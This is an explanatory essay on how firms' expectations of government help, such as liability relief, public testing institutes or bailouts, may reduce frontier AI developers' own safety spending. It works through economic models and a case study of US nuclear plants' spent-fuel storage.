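# How expected government solutions affect private safety investment by AI developers

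## What does it mean to leave a risk to government?

A company whose product could cause serious harm can pay for a safeguard now or count on the government to deal with the risk later. Suppose a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) finds, shortly before a release, that its new model can help an amateur break into computer networks. The company could delay the release for two months while engineers build filters to block that use. It could also release on schedule because its managers believe that a government agency will soon test every such model, or that the state will compensate the victims of a large attack. Economists have long studied such choices by nuclear power companies, fuel retailers and banks. They know much less about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

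An expected government solution is a public measure that a firm believes will deal with a risk. The firm acts on that belief, even if the measure does not exist yet or never will.

### Four things a firm may expect

A government can take over the hazard itself, as the US government agreed to do with spent fuel from nuclear plants. It can also leave the hazard on the firm's site and pay for any harm, as US states do through funds that pay to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks.

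A firm that expects government to set a standard or run a central test still does the safety work and pays for it, but hopes to learn from government how much safety is enough. The European Union's AI Act Code of Practice is a loose example because it is not binding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the developers that have signed it. The US equivalent is looser still. Six AI companies and President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). But the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so signatories cannot yet hand their testing to the federal government.

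Finally, government can coordinate or slow the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and said some of this would need government support. A developer that relies on this kind of government action expects its rivals to be delayed too, so it may lose very little of the ground it would lose by slowing down alone.

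One law can do several of these things at once. The legislation Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would combine required testing and auditing with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

### What a developer spends on safety, and why outsiders can seldom see it

Private safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and delay that a firm accepts in order to make its product less dangerous. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI, counted testing during development, study of a system's social effects before release, and a willingness to delay or abandon a project. For a frontier developer today the main items are:

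- testing before release;
- safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons;
- security for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run;
- alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend;
- delay.

Delay is easy to overlook because it does not appear in a budget. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Askell and colleagues, delay can hurt a company because the first to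 arrive may lock in customers and obtain scarce hardware and staff before its competitors do. They concede that this advantage does not always exist, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and act with more certainty about regulation.

Some spending on AI risk falls outside the definition. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm from AI. This work may be worth funding, but it does not in itself make OpenAI's products less dangerous.

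Outsiders can seldom measure any of this. Anthropic, which has published more than most, wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. In the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, but it gave no figure for spending on that research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In September 2026 the company disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, as did 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out, as reported by Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

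The 6% figure is hard to interpret. It covers a single week, and Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, which lowers the figure. Some safety research also depends more on people than on computers, a limitation that Anthropic itself acknowledged, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety's share can also fall while the amount of computing power it gets grows. If total research computing doubled while safety's share fell from 6% to 5%, safety work would get two thirds more computing power than before.

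Better accounting would help only partly, because much of the work serves both purposes. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabeling their activities. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect metric, and chose to err toward overcounting capability work.

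Access does not fully solve the problem either. METR, an evaluation organization, had unusually close access to Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The assessment covered the speed of research, not safety budgets, but a detailed safety budget would probably raise the same objection because it would show competitors how a company allocates its people and machines.

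### When is government the reason?

Firms can spend too little on safety without thinking about government at all. The usual cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger the people in the car, who may buy another make next time, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who were never customers. Unless the law or public anger makes the manufacturer pay for those injuries, it has too little reason to prevent them.

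Safety research is expensive up front, and its benefits also spill over to companies that did not pay for it, so firms probably do too little exploratory research, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues. Market pressure partly offsets this. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an AI provider invests in safety because business customers, who bear costs when a model goes wrong, will pay higher fees for a safer one. This incentive covers only the customers' own losses, so it does little to protect third parties, such as patients in a hospital that loses power in a cyberattack.

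Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else, such as an insurer, a fund or a treasury, will bear part of the loss. The standard example is a driver who stops locking the car once insurance covers theft. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that the US Treasury Secretary used similar reasoning in 2026 when he urged Congress to refuse AI developers an exemption from liability.

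Crowding out occurs when private provision falls because public provision rises or because firms expect it to rise. Suppose a government adds $10 million to the testing of AI models and developers respond by cutting $4 million from their own tests. Crowding out is then 40%, and total testing still grows by $6 million. Total testing shrinks only if firms cut more than the government adds. This can easily happen for a while if firms make cuts when the funding is announced and the public money comes two years later.

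Deferral means that a firm cuts or postpones its own safety work because it expects a public body to deal with the risk. It overlaps with moral hazard and crowding out but is narrower. Moral hazard is a motive, crowding out is a change in who provides safety, and deferral is a decision inside the firm. A firm can defer without moral hazard. For example, it may know that it would bear the whole loss from an accident and still wait because its managers believe an agency will remove the hazard in time.

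A cut in safety work is therefore weak evidence of deferral. Askell and colleagues argue that competition alone can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like, and a manager who drops a test to beat a rival to market is not relying on government. Asking for a law is not in itself deferral either. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, and Askell and colleagues explain that a well-meaning company might do so because, without liability or a rule, safeguards against misuse may cost more than they return. Amodei asked for legislation in the same essay that disclosed the six-week delay.

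### Less spending, less safety, or only later?

If firms cut safety spending because they expect public action, people may or may not be worse off. Suppose five developers each spend $10 million a year testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and a government announces a testing institute.

In the bad case, the developers drop their tests, but the institute turns out to have only enough staff to test two models a year. Private spending falls by $50 million, the developers release three models untested, and total safety falls.

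The same $50 million cut can also leave society better off. If the institute employs weapons specialists with access to classified information that no company has, and tests all five models properly for $20 million, society spends $30 million less and gets better tests. A researcher who sees only the companies' accounts could not tell this case from the bad one.

Developers may instead only postpone testing. They suspend it for a year, wait for the institute to publish its methods, and then buy exactly the tests it asks for, so their spending over a decade hardly changes. This can be sensible, since a firm that builds its own tests early may have to discard them when the official ones appear. The danger is that firms release untested models in the meantime. Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, and at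 that pace a year without tests could cover several releases. If the institute's methods keep slipping by another year, postponement turns into the bad case even if nobody at the firms ever decided to give up testing.

To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher needs to measure accidents or the quality of protection for long enough to see whether the postponed work gets done.

### How could anyone prove it?

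A researcher first has to show that expecting a government solution caused the firm to cut its safety spending. Nobody can observe what the firm would have spent without that expectation. Comparing its spending before and after an announcement does not isolate the effect, because prices, technology and public opinion change over the same months. Comparing firms that expect help with firms that do not also fails to isolate it if the two groups differed from the start.

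Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are policy changes that affect some firms but not similar ones. In a famous case from labor economics, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania in February and November 1992. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 that April, while Pennsylvania had not. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains that the change in Pennsylvania's employment stands in for what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase.

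The calculation, called difference-in-differences, needs only four numbers. Suppose a government promises to pay for cleaning up chemical spills in the north of a country but not in the south. The table gives invented figures for average yearly safety spending per plant, in thousands of dollars.

| | Before the promise | After the promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern plants | 100 | 104 | +4 |
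| Southern plants | 80 | 92 | +12 |

Northern plants spent more after the promise than before it, and they still spent more than southern ones. Either comparison alone would make the promise look harmless. But southern spending rose by 12 with no promise at all, perhaps because insurers everywhere had become stricter. Had the north kept pace, its plants would have reached 112, and they reached 104. The estimated effect is

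(104 − 100) − (92 − 80) = −8,

a cut of $8,000 per plant. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains why the subtraction works: looking at changes within each group cancels whatever permanently sets the groups apart, such as larger plants in the north, and comparing the groups within the same period cancels whatever affected both.

The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the promise, an assumption called parallel trends. No one can check this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to judging studies of pandemic policy, treats that as a minimal requirement, not as proof. If a new safety inspector arrived in the north in the same year, the comparison would be invalid even if the earlier trends matched perfectly.

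The assumption also depends on the choice of scale, which is one reason *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that the method generally should not be classed with designs that resemble experiments. Southern spending rose by 15%. If northern spending would have grown by the same percentage instead of the same amount, it would have reached 115, and the effect is −11. The choice of scale can even change the sign of the effect. If northern plants had ended at 113, the promise would seem to have raised spending by 1 assuming growth by the same amount, but lowered it by 2 assuming growth by the same percentage.

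Firms may also react when they first hear of a measure, well before the law takes effect. If northern plants had already cut their spending from 110 to 100 while the legislature was still debating, a study that used 100 as its baseline would miss most of the effect. The baseline has to come from before managers expected the promise, and researchers often have to guess when that was.

The method is hard to apply to frontier developers because there are only a handful of them, they sell in the same markets, and they all learn of a likely federal law on the same day. Six of them signed the White House accord together, which leaves few comparable companies outside it. The method would also have to compare safety spending, and the best public figure so far is the share of computing power that one company used for safety in one week of July.

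## Why would a firm that expects public help spend less on safety?

In the standard economic account, a firm spends on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected accident costs. A firm that expects public help expects to pay for less of the harm from an accident, so it stops at a lower level of spending.

### How much safety is worth buying

Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and the law makes the firm responsible for all of it. If the firm spends nothing on safety, the chance of an accident is 10%. If it spends s million dollars, the chance is

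p(s) = 0.1·e^(−0.02s),

where e is about 2.718. Put simply, every further $35 million halves the risk. The numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve is conventional. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, likewise assumed that care makes accidents less likely, but by less and less as the firm takes more of it.

The first $1 million of safety spending lowers the chance of an accident by about 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $20 million when $10 billion is at stake. By the time the firm has spent $150 million, the chance is down to 0.5%, and the firm stops there because another million would prevent only about $1 million of expected loss.

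Now suppose the firm expects government to bear a share m of the loss. It chooses s to minimize

s + (1 − m)·10,000·0.1·e^(−0.02s),

which is its safety spending plus the loss it expects to pay itself, in millions of dollars. The sum is smallest when one more million of spending saves the firm exactly one million of expected loss, so that 20(1 − m)·e^(−0.02s) = 1. Solving for s gives

s = 50·ln(20(1 − m)),

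where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of the loss the firm expects government to bear | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Spending plus expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 40% | 124 | 0.83% | 208 |
| 80% | 69 | 2.5% | 319 |

A firm that counts on government for 80% of the loss saves about $80 million on safety, while expected harm rises from $50 million to $250 million. The firm has no financial reason to prevent this increase, because its own share of the expected harm is $50 million in every row. The net cost to society also grows much faster than the expected help, from about $8 million when the firm counts on government for 40% of the loss to about $120 million at 80%. A firm that counts on government for 95% of the loss spends nothing on safety.

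Expected help can also lead a firm to take on projects it would otherwise drop. Without help, this project is worth doing only if it brings in more than $200 million. A firm that expects government to bear 80% of the loss faces a total cost of $119 million, so it would go ahead if the project brought in $150 million, even though the project costs society $319 million. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to release a model at all, and the effect on that decision would not show up in its safety budget.

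The result depends on a firm being able to buy a little more or less safety. If a single $50 million filter removed the whole risk, the firm would buy it even if it expected government to bear 80% of the loss, because avoiding the remaining 20% would save the firm $200 million. Nobody knows whether safety in frontier AI is more like the adjustable spending or the single filter.

### Belief is enough

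The share m is the probability that help comes multiplied by the share of the loss it would cover. A firm that thinks there is a 50% chance that government will pay 80% of the loss has an m of 0.4, the same as a firm that is certain government will pay 40%. Both spend $124 million if they care only about average costs. A firm that dislikes gambles would treat the two cases differently.

If managers believe there is an even chance that government will pay, the firm cuts its safety spending by $26 million and the chance of an accident rises to 0.83%, even if government never intended to pay. A generous scheme that managers have never heard of has no effect on their spending.

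The formula also applies to a firm that expects a public body to remove the hazard. If managers think there is a 40% chance that the hazard will be gone before it can do harm, their expected loss falls by 40% and they spend $124 million on safety. The formula is harder to apply to an expected standard, because a firm may gain from waiting to see what the standard requires or from acting early to prevent it.

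Government may instead make accidents less harmful. Suppose a public emergency team would halve the harm from an accident, to $5 billion. The firm would then spend $115 million on safety, the same as if government promised to pay half of the full $10 billion. The total of safety spending and expected harm would fall from $200 million to $165 million with the team, before counting the team's cost, but would rise to $215 million with the promise to pay.

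A firm bears some losses whatever government does. If an accident would also drive away customers worth $1 billion in future profits, a firm that expects government to bear 80% of the other harm spends $90 million on safety instead of $69 million. Frontier developers probably have a lot to lose this way, at least from accidents the public can trace to a particular model.

### Firms that cannot pay in full

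A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they can lose at most $30,000.

Suppose the firm in the worked example is worth only $2 billion. It spends $69 million on safety, the same as if government had promised to bear 80% of the loss. If government then announces that it will pay for any harm above $2 billion, the victims get another $8 billion, but the firm still spends $69 million because it still stands to lose its $2 billion.

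A promise of public help reduces safety spending only if it covers losses that the firm would otherwise have borne. Even a promise to pay the first $1 billion would make no difference, because the remaining $9 billion would still bankrupt the firm. But if the owners expect a 50% chance of a rescue that lets them keep their company, their expected loss in an accident falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. Safety spending then drops to $35 million, and the chance of an accident doubles to 5%.

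In Shavell's model, firms with very few assets take no care, and above some level ($500 million in the worked example) care rises with wealth. Shavell assumed for simplicity that safety spending does not use up the assets at risk, but dropping this assumption lowers the example's $2 billion firm's spending only from $69.3 million to $68.8 million. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* accepts an exception to the general pattern, that judgment-proof firms can sometimes be too careful, but argues that this cannot happen where precaution makes accidents smaller but not less likely.

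Safety spending also depends on the liability rule. So far the firm has faced strict liability, so it pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose courts set due care at $150 million. A firm worth $4 billion would spend $104 million on safety under strict liability. If it spent the same amount under the negligence rule, it would also face $50 million in expected payments, for a total of $154 million, so it prefers to spend the $150 million and owe nothing. The firm worth $2 billion would still take less than due care, since that costs it only $119 million in total.

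A negligence rule can also keep modest public help from reducing safety spending. A firm rich enough to pay the whole $10 billion loss would still meet the standard if it expected government to bear 40% of it. Once the expected share passes about 63%, carelessness costs the firm less than meeting the standard, and its safety spending falls abruptly. This requires a court to know what due care is, which is difficult for a technology as new as frontier AI.

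The largest AI developers are worth far more than $2 billion. They could pay for many accidents themselves, so a promise of public help would cover more of the losses they would otherwise bear. A small company that adapts someone else's model may have so little to lose that the same promise hardly affects its conduct. Some of the accidents people fear from AI would cause losses greater than any company's assets.

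### Why insurance need not make firms careless

Private insurance also shifts losses away from a firm. In a 1972 paper, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker examined how it affects precaution. They distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. For an AI developer, vetting everyone with access to its model weights is self-protection, and being able to shut down a faulty model within minutes is self-insurance.

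Self-insurance competes with bought insurance because both help only when something has gone wrong. Self-protection can either compete with bought insurance or complement it. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, explained that this depends on whether insurers monitor self-protection and reward it with lower premiums. They thought insurers were rather unlikely to do so in typical health insurance, where premiums reflect a community's average risk (passage reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*).

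Suppose the firm in the worked example insures itself against the full $10 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $250 million if the firm has a 2.5% chance of an accident and $50 million if it has a 0.5% chance. If the insurer can see the firm's precautions, the firm therefore spends the full $150 million on safety to save $200 million in premiums, even though it would pay nothing after an accident.

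If the insurer cannot see the firm's precautions, the firm pays the same premium whether or not it takes them, so it spends nothing on them. The chance of an accident rises to 10%, and an insurer that foresees this must charge $1 billion. Ehrlich and Becker, in a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, concluded that insurance would usually discourage self-protection in such a case, because insurance mainly narrows the gap between a firm's income with and without an accident.

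Public help often resembles cover from an insurer that cannot observe a firm's precautions. The firm pays nothing for it, or pays a fee that does not depend on those precautions. It spends less on safety because taking more care would not reduce what it pays. Government could avoid this through risk-based pricing, charging more when a firm's equipment, conduct or record makes a loss more likely.

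Government could require firms to insure, since many would not do so voluntarily. A person with $30,000 who buys cover for $100,000 of harm spends seven tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. But Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can reduce care. In his example, an electric utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how often the utility inspects the plant or how well it trains operators, the utility may spend less on both. Without the insurance, it would at least have its own $200 million at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot.

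Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that insurance reduced toxic leaks from underground storage tanks, in an industry where small firms could escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Tanks are equipment, though, and Shavell expected insurers to have more trouble with behavior. A lot of AI safety work is behavior, such as how hard a team tries to make its own model misbehave. I expect an insurer would find it easier to confirm that a developer ran a test than to judge whether the test was any good.

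### When the safety work benefits everyone

Some safety work is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it no matter who paid for it. One example is a published method for detecting deception in AI models. The theory of crowding out deals with contributions to public goods.

*The Private Provision of a Public Good* (Warr, 1983) proved that moving income between contributors leaves the total they provide unchanged, even if they have different tastes. Suppose two developers have $90 million each and both pay for shared research. Each one's benefit is the money it keeps multiplied by the total spent on the research, so each gives until the money it keeps equals that total. Each gives $30 million, for a total of $60 million. If $20 million is moved from one developer to the other, the poorer one gives $10 million, the richer one gives $50 million, and the total is still $60 million.

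Government spending on safety research can also displace private spending. If government taxes two developers $10 million each and spends the $20 million on the research, each developer treats the tax as a contribution it has already made and cuts its own contribution by $10 million, so the total stays the same.

Warr's proof applies only if everyone affected already contributes and nobody loses more than they were giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers change who contributes and how much is given in total. In the example, moving $40 million leaves the poorer developer with $50 million. That developer stops contributing, the richer one gives $65 million, and the total rises by $5 million.

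How much public funding crowds out private spending also depends on who pays. A public AI testing institute would normally draw on general taxation, and most taxpayers do not fund AI safety research. If those taxpayers supply the $20 million, the two developers together cut their contributions by about $13 million, or two thirds of the public funding, and total research grows by almost $7 million.

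Warr also assumed that there is only one privately funded public good and that contributors care only about its total. Bernheim (1986) argued that the second assumption has untenable implications. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni tested the theory in the laboratory and found that crowding out was incomplete. Subjects who paid the tax cooperated more than the theory predicts, which Andreoni took as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving. Another experiment, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, found that redistribution left the total unchanged, as Warr predicted, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

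Barbieri and Malueg showed that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be below, equal to, or above 100%, so private provision can fall by more than public provision rises.

A developer usually benefits privately from safety work, since a safer model is easier to sell and publishing good research helps recruit scientists. Expected public help should therefore reduce private spending least on filters and tests for a company's own products, and most on basic research that any rival could use. Even in basic research, a public laboratory may displace very little private work if it studies a different problem from the developer's.

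### Helpers who find it hard to refuse

The theories so far assume that public help will come. James Buchanan's 1975 essay on the Samaritan's dilemma describes a helper who prefers helping to refusing, even though expecting help makes the recipient less careful. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, Buchanan saw this partly as a problem of strategic courage, the willingness to refuse help now so that the recipient behaves better later.

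A government may rescue a firm even if it has no concern for the firm, because letting it fail would cost more. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about the Samaritan's motives, and argues that altruism alone cannot explain the dilemma. Suppose hospitals depend on a company's software, and its collapse would cost the public $6 billion while a rescue would cost $4 billion. After an accident, rescue is $2 billion cheaper whether or not the company was careful.

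The dilemma weakens if the helper expects to face similar choices again. Suppose ten other firms like the one in the worked example each count on government for 80% of their losses, and the figures in the table are yearly. If one refusal persuaded all ten to expect nothing, society would gain about $1.2 billion a year, enough to recover the cost of the refusal in under two years. With only four other firms, recovering the cost would take more than four years, longer than many ministers stay in office. Frontier AI looks more like the second case because it has so few developers.

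*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) described a similar pattern in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, where the state covered firms' overspending through subsidies, tax exemptions and soft credit. In Kornai's account, a firm's budget constraint is softer the more likely the firm thinks it is that outside help will cover its overspending. The same belief enters m in the worked example. Kornai found that the problem was most extreme in socialist economies but also existed, to a lesser degree, in mixed economies.

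Kornai attributed soft budget constraints to paternalism, the unwillingness of higher authorities to let their firms fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that other reasons are stronger. A lender may rescue a firm simply to reduce its own losses. If a state bank has lent a factory $100 million, it might recover $30 million by closing it. If lending another $20 million would allow the factory to repay $60 million, the bank would be $10 million better off lending again than closing the factory, although it would never have agreed to lend $120 million at the start. The constraint hardens if the lender cannot provide more money, or if it would recover more by closing the factory.

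A soft budget constraint does not necessarily reduce safety spending, because the state may also cover safety costs. If government bears 80% of both accident losses and safety spending, the firm in the worked example again spends $150 million on safety. Public help reduces safety spending when it covers a larger share of accident losses than of safety costs.

### Why firms may not believe a refusal

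A government could try to solve this by announcing that it will never help. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why the announcement may fail, using the example of houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build there even if the government has said it won't protect them.

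Suppose 100 families would each gain $20,000 from living by the river, $2 million in all. Floods would cost them $8 million, and a levee costs $5 million. Once the families have moved in, the levee is worth building, but society has then spent $5 million to gain $2 million. If only ten families had moved in, floods would cost them $800,000, and no government would build a $5 million levee. The government can therefore credibly refuse to help ten families but not a hundred.

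A developer with few customers has little reason to expect a rescue. If banks, hospitals and government departments all rely on one company's models, its managers have more reason to expect one, whatever ministers have said. Several smaller developers could also expect a rescue if they all relied on the same safeguard, because a flaw in it could make them all fail at once.

Kydland and Prescott argued that a government can weigh all the future effects of its decision and still go wrong, because by the time it decides, people have already acted on what they expected it to do. The problem disappears only if people's expectations do not affect their earlier decisions, or if those decisions do not matter to society.

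One response is a binding rule, such as "no flood relief, period", the example in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*. But the legislature that passed the rule can repeal it after a flood. Governments do keep some promises they would gain from breaking, such as patents. Kydland and Prescott noted that withdrawing patent protection is the efficient policy once an invention exists, but that few people would seriously propose it. Patent holders can defend their rights in court, while taxpayers usually have no comparable way to stop a rescue.

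Government can pay the victims and still let the owners lose their company. This is easier to promise than refusing all help, because it does not leave injured people without support. It works only if the company's services can continue under new owners. Otherwise, government again faces pressure to rescue the company.

Government can also control the risky decision directly. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people build houses "in the absence of a law prohibiting" them, and a building ban would work even if everyone expected levees. The equivalent for AI would be a rule against releasing a model until it has passed certain tests. As Shavell cautions about safety regulation, such a rule would be only as good as the regulator's ability to devise the right requirements.

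## What happened when nuclear plants counted on someone else taking their waste?

In the 1960s and 1970s, American power companies designed nuclear plants assuming that someone else would soon take away the used fuel. Most of it is still at the plants. The country holds about 95,000 metric tons at nearly 75 sites and has no permanent place to put it, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026).

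### Pools built for a short stay

Spent fuel, which can no longer sustain an efficient chain reaction, comes out of the reactor hot and intensely radioactive. Operators cool it in a deep pool of water next to the reactor. How big the pool needs to be depends mostly on how long the fuel stays in it.

Nuclear plants originally planned to keep used fuel in pools on site for about six months, then send it to a reprocessing plant, where a company would extract uranium and plutonium for new fuel. The remaining waste would go to a federal repository, a permanent underground store. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described this plan in 1985. Because of the plan, designers gave more than 100 reactors small pools, according to the US National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006).

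Plant owners chose to build small pools for their spent fuel. In the mid-1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, noted that it had no regulation setting the size of the pools.

The expectation was reasonable at the time. By the mid-1970s, companies had built, begun or planned reprocessing plants in four states, with a combined capacity of more than 6,000 tons a year. A large reactor unloads about 20 tons of fuel at each refueling, according to the National Research Council, so the plants could have handled about 300 refuelings a year. That was more than enough for the nearly 200 reactors US companies had built or ordered, since operators refuel each one every year or two.

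### The reprocessing plants fail

Only two of those plants received commercial fuel. One, run by Nuclear Fuel Services at West Valley, New York, could reprocess about a ton a day. Commercial fuel was so scarce at first that about half of what the plant reprocessed came from a government plutonium reactor. The company stopped work in 1972 to triple the plant's capacity, but in 1976 it gave up seeking the new license it needed for the expansion.

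General Electric built the other plant at Morris, Illinois. In final tests in 1975, the company found that the plant would not perform acceptably without extensive changes, so it never reprocessed any fuel there. Morris became a storage pool instead, and its current storage license runs to 2042, according to *NRC issues GEH renewed used fuel storage facility licence to 2042* from World Nuclear News.

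On April 7, 1977, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing to limit the spread of plutonium that could be used in weapons. He also refused federal support for a third plant, at Barnwell, South Carolina. The decision closed off the original plan, which was already failing. Technical problems had ruled out both finished plants, and the falling price of fresh uranium had made recycled fuel hard to sell. President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not return.

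### A promise without a date

Operators now had small pools and nowhere to send the spent fuel. On October 18, 1977, the Department of Energy announced that the federal government would take ownership of the fuel for a one-time fee, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded, but the department did not say when this would happen.

The best evidence of deferral in this case is how companies responded to the announcement. General Electric had applied that April to enlarge its storage at Morris. After the announcement it asked to suspend the application indefinitely, and in a later filing with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it gave the department's new policy as the reason. J. Dexter Peach directed energy work at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In his *Statement of J. Dexter Peach* to a House subcommittee, Peach (1979) reported that other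 companies' storage plans had stalled too. The GAO's *Federal facilities for storing spent nuclear fuel*, released the same day, blamed the policy for delays and even cancellations, although the industry was technically able to provide the storage itself.

Many operators with the least room in their pools left the promised federal help out of their plans. The Department of Energy had projected that the owners of 57 reactors would need about 4,000 tons of outside storage by 1988. Many of those owners told GAO that their shortages were too urgent to rely on federal help. Peach estimated that the owners would need only about 1,430 tons after the on-site expansions they had definitely decided on.

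Both reactions make sense. An operator whose pool would be full in 1983 had to find more space by then, whatever the government might do later. General Electric, by contrast, was offering storage to other companies, and a federal storage site could have taken its customers, so its decision looks more like crowding out than like an operator neglecting its own hazard. The evidence is thin because GAO relied heavily on what companies told it and had no comparison group of similar companies that had received no promise.

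### A contract with a date

Congress turned the promise into a contract through the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. Operators had to pay a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and in return the Department of Energy had to begin disposing of their spent fuel by January 31, 1998. Until then, operators remained responsible for storing it, with 1,900 tons of federal storage space available as a last resort.

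The fee made operators pay for disposal, but it gave them no reason to store the fuel more safely in the meantime. The owner of a reactor that produced 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year paid $7 million in fees, whether the storage pool was crammed or half empty.

The department came nowhere near meeting the date. As Holt (1998) explained in *Civilian Nuclear Spent Fuel Temporary Storage Options*, Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, the state fought the choice, and by 1998 the department expected to open the repository there in 2010 at the earliest. Congress had also barred the department from building a central temporary storage site until it had a license to construct the repository. Licensing of Yucca Mountain stopped in 2010, according to HSToday's *GAO Calls for Congressional Action on Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

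A federal court ruled in 1996 that the 1998 deadline was legally binding, and operators have been collecting damages for years. By September 30, 2025, the government had paid them $12.2 billion and expected to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025). A year later, a federal appeals court upheld a further $145 million for the owners of three closed plants (Goldberg, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case*).

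Even the estimate of the remaining liability is optimistic, because it assumes that Congress will change the law to allow central temporary storage and will keep paying for it. Around 2014, the department put its future liability at only $21.4 billion, assuming it would start collecting fuel in 2021. GAO noted that each postponement had added to the bill.

The damages come from general federal funds, not from the fees. Operators' customers paid about $750 million a year in fees until a court ended the charge in 2014 (Los Angeles Times, *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions*, 2014). The fund they paid into still holds about $51 billion. In fiscal year 2025, the government paid $1.1 billion in damages, while Congress appropriated about $67 million for nuclear waste disposal and work on storing the fuel.

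Money was therefore not the obstacle, at least not in the usual sense. The government had collected enough to start, and each year it was paying far more for failing to take the waste than it spent on the program. A firm that checks only whether a public program has funding could badly overestimate the program's chances of success.

### Denser pools, then dry casks

Operators dealt with the shortage by packing the pools more tightly. The original racks held the fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) well apart so that water could circulate between them. From the late 1970s, operators installed racks that removed many of the gaps, which raised the capacity of some pools by up to five times, according to the National Research Council.

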